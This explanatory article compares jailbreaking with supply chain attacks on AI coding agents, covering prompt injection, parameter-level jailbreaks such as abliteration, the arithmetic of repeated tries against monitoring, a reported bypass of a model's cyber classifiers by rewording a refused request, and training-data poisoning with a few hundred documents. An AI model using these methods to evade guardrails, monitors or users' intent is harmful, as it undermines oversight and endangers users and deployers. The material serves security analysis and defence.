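# How jailbreaking and supply chain attacks on AI agents differ

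## The parts of an AI agent and who can attack them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. An agent is worth attacking because it can change files, spend money and move data, while a chatbot only returns text.

Jailbreaking and supply chain attacks are two different ways to make an AI agent cause harm. In jailbreaking, the agent's own user tries to persuade it to ignore the limits its developer set. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a component, meaning anything that goes into the agent or that the agent loads, and so reaches everyone who uses that component. Who can carry out either attack depends on how the agent works and where its parts come from.

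### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent's model cannot run the test itself. A program around it, called the harness, sends it text and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt (all the text the model will read) and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

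Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents a rival coding agent, lists six steps for the same job: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Longer jobs chain dozens of actions, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that enters at the third step is normally still there at the fortieth. It may not survive if the context window (the most text the model can take in at once) fills up, because the harness in both products then compresses the conversation into a summary.

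Only a small part of that text comes from the user. In a Codex prompt, the programmer's request comes last, after a system message, the definitions of the available tools, the model's standing instructions, a description of the sandbox, any instructions the harness finds in configuration and project files, and a note on the current folder.

### What the coding agent contains

The company's agent has six parts that matter for security, apart from the harness, which in this case comes from the model developer.

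| Part | What it does in the example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Reads the prompt and picks the next action, on the developer's servers | Model developer |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions, such as "never push to the main branch" | The company, on top of the developer's own text |
| Skill | Explains how to prepare a software release, with a script to do it | An outside author |
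| MCP server | Offers tools to read and update the bug tracker | An outside software firm |
| Software packages | Provide the open-source code that the project builds on | Many outside authors |
| Stored credential | Lets the agent push code to the company's repository | The company |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to other systems. Its software development kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The model chooses a tool, the harness forwards the call,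 and the server's result goes into the context. The model therefore reads text by the server's publisher in both the tool's description and its result.

The list can also change, so the tools the company reviewed in March may not be the ones its agent sees in June. A server may also attach annotations to its tools, such as a label marking a tool as read-only. The protocol's maintainers suggest in a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), that a harness might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask the user before running a destructive one. Whether the programmer is asked can then depend on a label that the tool's own publisher wrote. Under the specification, harnesses should distrust annotations unless they trust the server, so the protection depends on which servers they trust.

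Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. When the agent starts, it loads the name and a short description of every installed skill. It loads the full instructions only once it decides that a task calls for them, and the scripts later still. An experimental field lets the author list tools that the skill is pre-approved to use. Plugins, the remaining common kind of extension, are packages that can install several skills, servers and other extensions at once.

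The software packages can take effect without the model reading them. When the agent builds or tests the project, they run as ordinary code on the programmer's machine, where the credential is stored. Claude Code can by design run any command that its user could run in a terminal, so the agent's privilege (what it may reach or change) is roughly the programmer's own unless somebody restricts it.

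### The parties and what they are trusted with

Five parties have some influence over this agent. The model developer trains the model and is responsible for its general behavior. The deployer, here the company, picks the components, writes the system prompt and grants the privileges. The user sets the tasks, and the developer and deployer expect the user to stay within limits. Component publishers supply the skill, the server and the packages, and everyone downstream trusts them to ship what they describe, both now and in every later update. Outsiders have no role in the system and nobody means to trust them, but the agent may read bug reports, web pages and emails that they write.

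One person may hold several of these roles. A programmer who installs a coding agent on a private laptop is both deployer and user, and has nobody else to vet the components. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility in much the same way and adds that a failure can do more damage when the user has granted more permissions.

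The developer and the deployer use guardrails, which are any restrictions on what a model will say or do, to enforce their limits on users. Developers train some guardrails into the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, on the company's written rules for model behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. The model should follow the hard safety rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. Other guardrails are instructions in the system prompt. Others are separate filters, such as the classifiers that the Frontier Model Forum describes, which flag attacks in a model's input, output or internal activations.

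Coding agents add a check on actions. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Claude Code can ask the user before every file edit and shell command, but in current versions an ordinary terminal session starts in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead of the user and blocks the risky ones without asking.

A guardrail is weaker than a limit on privilege. In the example, the system prompt instructs the agent never to push to the main branch. If the stored credential allows such a push, the only safeguard is the model following that instruction.

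Developers also rank the parties whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic names three "principals" for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its service (called deployers above) and the end users. Component publishers are not on the list, although the text of a skill consists entirely of instructions for the agent to follow. In practice, the agent treats a publisher's instructions as if they had the authority of whoever installed the component.

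### How security researchers define a class of attack

It is hard to tell from the damage alone what kind of attack took place. If a stranger obtains the company's credential, the cause might be the programmer, a bug report with hidden instructions, or a malicious package. Researchers therefore ask who the attacker is, what they can control, and what they want.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a shared vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It describes four attacker capabilities for generative AI.

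- Query access means that the attacker can send the model input and see what comes back. The programmer has it, as does anyone who steals the programmer's login.
- Resource control means that the attacker can alter material the model will take in while it works, such as a document or a web page. A stranger who can file a bug report has a little of it.
- Training data control means that the attacker can insert or change some of the examples from which a model learns. Developers collect much of this data from the open web, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a dataset points to and replace what is on it.
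- Model control means that the attacker can modify the model's parameters, through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. With a hosted model this is mostly out of reach for anyone but the developer. Had the company downloaded its model from a third party, the third party would have had it.

Attackers also have four possible goals. An attack on availability stops others from using the system, for instance by giving the agent an endless task. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose, as when a coding agent commits code with a deliberate flaw. An attack on privacy extracts information such as the credential. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. For example, a programmer may want malware from an agent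 that should refuse to write it.

An attacker's capability and goal vary independently. A user who can only query the agent might want forbidden output, the hidden system prompt, or a sequence of tool calls that compromises the server behind the agent. The attacker's identity also matters because it determines who the victim is. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in content that a model reads, the person harmed is often the user.

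The four capabilities fit an agent less well than a chatbot because they all concern the model, its training data or what it reads. Someone who writes a software package may have none of these capabilities and still have code running on the company's machine. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, and they mention third-party plugins. But they limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so its supply chain category covers only poisoned data and poisoned models. A skill is only partly covered, because the model reads its instructions but its script is ordinary software. Describing attacks on an agent therefore requires a fifth capability, control over a component's code.

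*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and argues that designers can't tell from labels like "jailbreaking" or "poisoning" which part of a system is vulnerable. For example, an input with tiny mathematical perturbations and a document that corrupts an agent's stored memory can both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first has to be fixed in the model and the second in the memory. The survey proposes sorting attacks into seven layers instead, from the foundation model up to governance. The criticism is fair, but defenders also need to know whether the person at the keyboard is the attacker or the victim, which the older scheme captures and the layers leave out.

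### One channel for instructions and data

Unlike most software, a language model does not keep commands separate from the data they work on. It receives the system prompt, the skill, the tool descriptions, the bug report and the programmer's request as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and continues that sequence with a likely next token.

Vassilev and colleagues compare the resulting weakness to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they don't separate instructions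 from data internally. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the screening model to approve the candidate, nothing guarantees that the model will treat that line only as data. Both accounts agree on the cause, but David C is more convincing about the analogy, because engineers who think of SQL injection will look for a complete fix.

Developers try to train models to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should treat only as information. Each item in a Codex prompt has one of these roles, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Under an early version of OpenAI's rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were supposed to treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information and not follow them. This training helps, but the role labels are in the same sequence of tokens as everything else, and training only makes it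 likely that the model will respect them.

This means that a jailbreaking user's words compete directly with the guardrails in the system prompt, and that a component can steer the agent through a description or a skill that the agent merely reads. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that other people can always trick into acting for them. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. By that rule, the company's agent would lose its credential whenever it opened a stranger's bug report.

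A tampered package runs when the agent builds the project, whether or not the model has read any of it, so even a model that could tell instructions from data perfectly would not stop it.

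## What jailbreaking is and how it works

A jailbreak is input that a system's own user writes to get past its guardrails. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define it a little more narrowly, as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs.

Jailbreaking is a direct prompting attack, so the attacker is the user and has only query access. The user's goal is to get around the model's restrictions and misuse it. Vassilev and colleagues put supply chain attacks and indirect prompt injection in two other families.

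A jailbreak gets around a model's restrictions but doesn't add to its abilities. The resulting harm depends on what the model could already do and, for an agent, on its privileges. An agent's outputs include its tool calls, so a programmer who persuades a coding agent to push to the main branch, against its system prompt, has jailbroken it, as has one who gets it to write malware.

Jailbreaking is also deliberate, so a user who accidentally gets past a filter with an innocent question isn't jailbreaking the model. A researcher who probes the guardrails on purpose is, even with the developer's permission.

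### Three borderline cases

If a model answers a harmful request straight away, its guardrails have a gap, but the user has not jailbroken it, because there was no restriction to circumvent. It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has occurred when a model refuses one wording of a request and accepts another. The second wording might be a way around the refusal, or it might be a different request that the developer never meant to refuse. A dispute over this question took Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, off the market in June 2026.

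Suppose a shop's assistant has a system prompt that limits it to the shop's products, and a customer persuades it to write a school essay. This is a jailbreak because the user got around the deployer's restriction on outputs, and the definition doesn't require the forbidden output to be dangerous. Security writers often call it direct prompt injection. Model developers worry much less about such cases than about jailbreaks that produce dangerous outputs. Anthropic leaves tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt out of its severity scale for jailbreaks, and publishes those prompts itself. The shop may worry more than the developer does, particularly if its assistant can issue refunds.

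Finally, someone may download a model with open weights and change those weights so that it stops refusing. This has the same goal as a jailbreak, but it relies on control of the model rather than query access, so the NIST definition excludes it. Many researchers still call it jailbreaking. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three such "parameter-level" jailbreaks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first trains the model to imitate harmful answers. The second uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its own answers break a safety policy. The third, called abliteration, involves no such training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

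All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the top of a five-point scale, but their side effects differed a great deal. Imitation damaged the models' other abilities the most. For example, it lowered Llama's score on an easy science quiz from 73.9 to 42.4, while the abliterated version scored 74.2. Rewarding harmful answers in a single category, such as one kind of crime, produced a model that complied in nearly all the others too.

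These methods differ from prompting in practice because a person who holds the model's weights can run it without a filter or an account that the developer could close. Defences that rely on monitoring what users type are therefore useless against that person.

### Why refusals fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced successful jailbreaks to two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

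Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible. A jailbreak of this type makes refusal conflict with another behavior that training has strongly reinforced, such as staying in a role or keeping to a format the user has demanded. The model then sometimes complies with the harmful request.

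Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples. It may understand a rare language or an unusual encoding well enough to answer a question in it, even though nobody trained it to refuse requests in that form. A jailbreak of this type takes a request the model would normally refuse and puts it in such a form.

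More safety training can narrow the second gap, but each new ability may open another. It helps less with the first, because a model that always put caution ahead of its other aims would be useless. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a problem for developers who rely on small, cheap filters, because a filter that can't decode a prompt can't flag what it contains.

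Kabir and Tiganj found indirect evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply. Their reward-trained models answered harmful requests while still rating them as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Telling the Qwen version to reflect on safety first lowered its harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0. Kabir and Tiganj also argue that the imitation-trained models had lost this awareness and so barely responded to reflection, but their Llama results don't fit this explanation. The imitation-trained Llama model's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reward-trained model's, which fell from 5.0 to 2.7. Kabir and Tiganj altered the models' weights rather than their prompts, so their results don't prove that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way.

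*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also gives a more general reason to expect failures. A model or filter learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, and a line learned this way will be wrong somewhere. This implies that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out but can't rule them out.

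### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one piece of added text that works for many requests. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any forbidden question. A non-universal jailbreak works for only one request or a few, so an attacker may get a model's help with one step of a cyberattack and then have to find another jailbreak for the next step, whereas a universal jailbreak may work for all of them.

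Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ in breadth. Under the CNAS definition, one can work across unrelated domains, such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, narrow harmful if it unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and minor if it only unblocks requests that were probably harmless and that the company blocks as a precaution. A developer can therefore truthfully say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak while outsiders keep finding smaller ones. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

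A jailbreak transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it for. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search on open models to find text that overcame the models' refusals. The same text often worked on commercial models whose weights they had not seen, though much better on some than on others.

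Attackers can avoid notice by developing a jailbreak on a private copy of an open model and then transferring only the finished prompt to the hosted model. In February 2026, AISI showed that an attacker can also work without an open model, by refining the attack using only the hosted model's responses. This method requires many queries to the hosted model, which gives its developer a chance to detect the attack.

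### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A guardrail that stops 99 attempts in 100 sounds strong, but the user can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is about 95%. Real values of p for the best-defended models are roughly this size. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, put the chance that a single attempt would extract help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. At those rates, an attacker would need roughly 210 independent attempts on Astra, or 50 on Neon, to have a 95% chance of success.

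The formula assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that the developer catches each failed try with probability d and then closes the account. Each try can now end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and the developer catches it, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back where they started.

Only the first two outcomes end the contest, so the chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught is

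p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05 this is about 17%, no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. Without a monitor, the attacker would be nearly certain to succeed, so even one that catches only one in 20 failed attempts makes a large difference. When p and d are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, so halving p or doubling d would have about the same effect, lowering the result to about 9%.

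This protection depends on how well the account ban keeps the attacker out. An attacker who can open 17 accounts, each with a 17% chance of success, is back to about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent runs on the attacker's own machine with open weights, d is zero.

Both formulas rely on the weak assumption that tries are independent. An average p of 0.01 could mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, sending one randomly chosen prompt 300 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 95% that independence would imply. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p over time. Fifty refused requests on one subject look far more suspicious than one, so d should rise with the number of tries, and a developer who spots a technique may patch it, which lowers p.

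Detecting a jailbreak after it has succeeded may still limit the damage. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it defends in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Catching an attacker a week later is of little use if they only wanted one answer, but it is more useful against a long hacking campaign that needs the model every day.

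### The Claude Fable 5 case

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The underlying model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5 came with classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests, including many that were probably harmless. Only these classifiers and Fable 5's other safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release.

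Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past them within days. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 for a security review. It refused, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

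Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and at their suggestion raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On June 12 officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of that day. A source at the company describes a 1 p.m. call that allowed 90 minutes to take the models down and gave no details of the threat, while an official describes hours of fruitless talks beginning early that morning.

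The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or elsewhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

#### The dispute over severity

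Anthropic called the finding a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The company said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without a bypass. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass wasn't a jailbreak at all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

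The administration's case started from Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. The company had then sold a public version that relied on guardrails. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that a trusted partner had broken through those guardrails and that Amodei had refused to repair them or withdraw the model. In remarks reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials made the larger technical claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied in the same article that the company had ever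 refused to fix anything.

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the bypass. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, from a copy of the letter, that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). On this view, the jailbreak mattered because it suggested that the guardrails would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from gaining access to Mythos, regardless of what the Amazon researchers had extracted.

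The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what the researchers obtained. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the order misguided and said the behaviour couldn't be fixed without weakening the model for defenders. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose Moussouris as a reviewer. The test also used known and planted flaws, so it can't show whether the same approach would have uncovered harder, unknown ones, as the officials' larger claim implies. The government has published no technical evidence for that claim.

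The case could also be described as either a jailbreak or a request that nobody meant to block. Fable 5 refused the researchers' request, and they got what they wanted by asking differently, which fits the NIST definition. But Anthropic lists repairing simple flaws among the benign uses that the classifiers should allow. Both descriptions are accurate because finding a flaw and fixing it are largely the same work.

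#### The fix and the end of the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and reports that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could stop the behaviour, at least for this technique, but right that stopping it would have a downside for honest users. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

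The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. If the old safeguards were already as strong as CAISI reportedly found, the classifier may not fully explain the decision.

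#### A shared severity scale

Both sides had argued about severity without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and soon published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed its own criteria four days before the controls ended.

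| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it give an attacker? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack then take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it last through a long agentic task? | No separate criterion | Depth |

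A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer from a model may still fail on an agent's ten-step task, because the model has nine more chances to refuse. AISI's testers found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agentic work, according to CNAS.

In Anthropic's draft, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. In one worked example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then. The same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

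Under that rule, the Amazon bypass would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Applying the scale would then have settled the June dispute in favour of the company that drafted it. It is still sensible to measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, since one that gives them nothing new does little harm, but the result depends heavily on who runs the comparison. Outside testers already complain that developers contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to act on them (Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry.

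The effort has since become industry-wide. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard score for ordinary software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

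## What a supply chain attack on an AI agent is

In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with one of the agent's components, and the deployer then installs it as part of their normal work. The attacker therefore doesn't need to send the agent anything, whereas a jailbreaker has to get a request past the model's guardrails.

Security engineers used the term "supply chain attack" long before AI agents existed. A program's supply chain is everything its makers got from others, including code libraries, build tools and the service that delivers updates. An attacker who tampers with one of these needs to break in only once, because the victims then install the compromised code themselves, often by accepting a routine update from a publisher they already trust.

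### Thompson's compiler

The classic argument about such attacks comes from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The argument concerns the compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs.

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the Unix login program and, while translating it, adds a second password that only the attacker knows. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
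2. The attacker adds a second alteration, which recognises the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations into any new version.
3. The attacker compiles this once, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deletes both alterations from the source.

All the source code is now clean, but every compiler built from it still has the backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), because the old binary puts it back. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however closely you inspect the source. He added that he could equally have used an assembler or a chip's microcode, and that tampering is harder to find at lower levels.

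The company in the earlier example could therefore review all of its own code and its system prompt and still not know whether the model, the bug tracker's server or the package installer is sound. Model weights are harder to check than a compiler because they are billions of numbers with no readable source. A coding agent that has been tampered with could also plant flaws in any program it helps build, much as Thompson's compiler did.

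Taken literally, the moral would rule out using any computer, since nobody makes all their own tools. Definitions written for AI instead list the places where trust can fail.

### Two definitions for AI

NIST's supply chain category covers only poisoned data and poisoned models. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoned model as one that an attacker has designed to be malicious and offers for others to build on.

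OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for ranking the security risks of web applications, takes a broader view in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released that December. The fourth entry, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" (ASI04), covers third-party agents, tools and related materials that may be malicious, compromised or altered in transit, according to the text quoted in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026). The components it covers include models, datasets, plug-ins, MCP servers, other agents, the registries where agents find tools, and update channels.

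OWASP's list for language model applications already had a supply chain entry, but it concentrates on dependencies that stay fixed once a system ships. Agents pick up tools and prompts while they run. An early public draft of OWASP's new entry, *ASI04*, argues that security therefore depends on what actually runs rather than on the list of declared components. The 2026 edition of the language model list ranks supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, whereas NIST treats poisoning as a supply chain attack.

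OWASP's definition is more useful for agents, but it is so broad that some cases are hard to classify. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server as its example of ASI04. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a version in which an attacker crafts metadata or parameters that make a GitHub tool return text suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. This can work without anyone altering the tool. The tool may only have passed on a stranger's text, which would make the attack an indirect prompt injection.

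*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) extends the idea further, to a "runtime supply chain" that includes the context an agent reads as it works. Under that definition, every web page an agent opens is a supplier. But a deployer chooses components and can examine them beforehand, which isn't true of the pages an agent happens to open. Restricting the term to tampering with components keeps this distinction and still covers the packages, servers and skills that NIST leaves out.

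### Honest bugs and components that were always malicious

Thompson remarked that his altered compiler code would be a "bug" if it were accidental, but was a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude ordinary design and implementation flaws from their taxonomy. An attacker who exploits an accidental bug may do just as much damage, but this is not a supply chain attack because nobody tampered with the component.

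A deployer can usually fix a bug by quickly installing the newest version, but if someone has tampered with the component, the newest version may contain the malicious change. A careful attacker will make a backdoor look like a mistake, so a deployer who finds a suspicious flaw may not know at first whether to update.

A component can also be malicious from its first release, in which case the publisher is the attacker. Both NIST and OWASP count this as a supply chain problem, which is reasonable because the component reaches users by the same route as one that was tampered with. But some checks that catch tampering will miss it, because nothing was altered. Comparing a new version with an old one reveals nothing if both are malicious, and a valid signature only proves that the component came from its publisher. The deployer has to judge whether the publisher can be trusted, or monitor what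 the component does.

### Seven places to tamper

Tampering can happen anywhere between the first training document and the last network hop.

| Layer | Who can tamper | What changes | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can edit or buy web pages that developers collect | What the model learns | Perhaps months later, when a trigger enters the prompt |
| Model weights | Whoever trains, adapts or republishes the model | The model's behaviour | When a trigger enters the prompt |
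| Model files | Whoever uploads the file | Code packed in with the weights | When a program loads the file |
| Software packages | A maintainer, or someone with a maintainer's access | Ordinary program code | On installation or when the code runs |
| MCP servers | The publisher or host | Tool descriptions, results or server code | When the model reads a description or calls a tool |
| Skills and plugins | The author, or an intruder in the author's repository | Instructions and scripts | When the agent loads or runs them |
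| Relay services | The operator, or an intruder | Prompts and replies in transit | On any model call |

Testing before deployment can miss a delayed attack because it only catches harm that appears during the test. Chu sorted attacks by how long they take to become visible and found that none of the surveyed benchmarks covered attacks that build up across sessions or stay dormant in the model's weights until triggered.

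### Poisoned training data

Web text is easy to tamper with. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. Researchers at the time generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to tamper with more text.

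Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

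Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken, and successful attacks produced increases above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but was no harder to poison.

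The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So as training sets grow, attackers need hardly any more poisoned documents and have more places to plant them.

The study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant. Its main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the later training that makes a raw model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, a trigger switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

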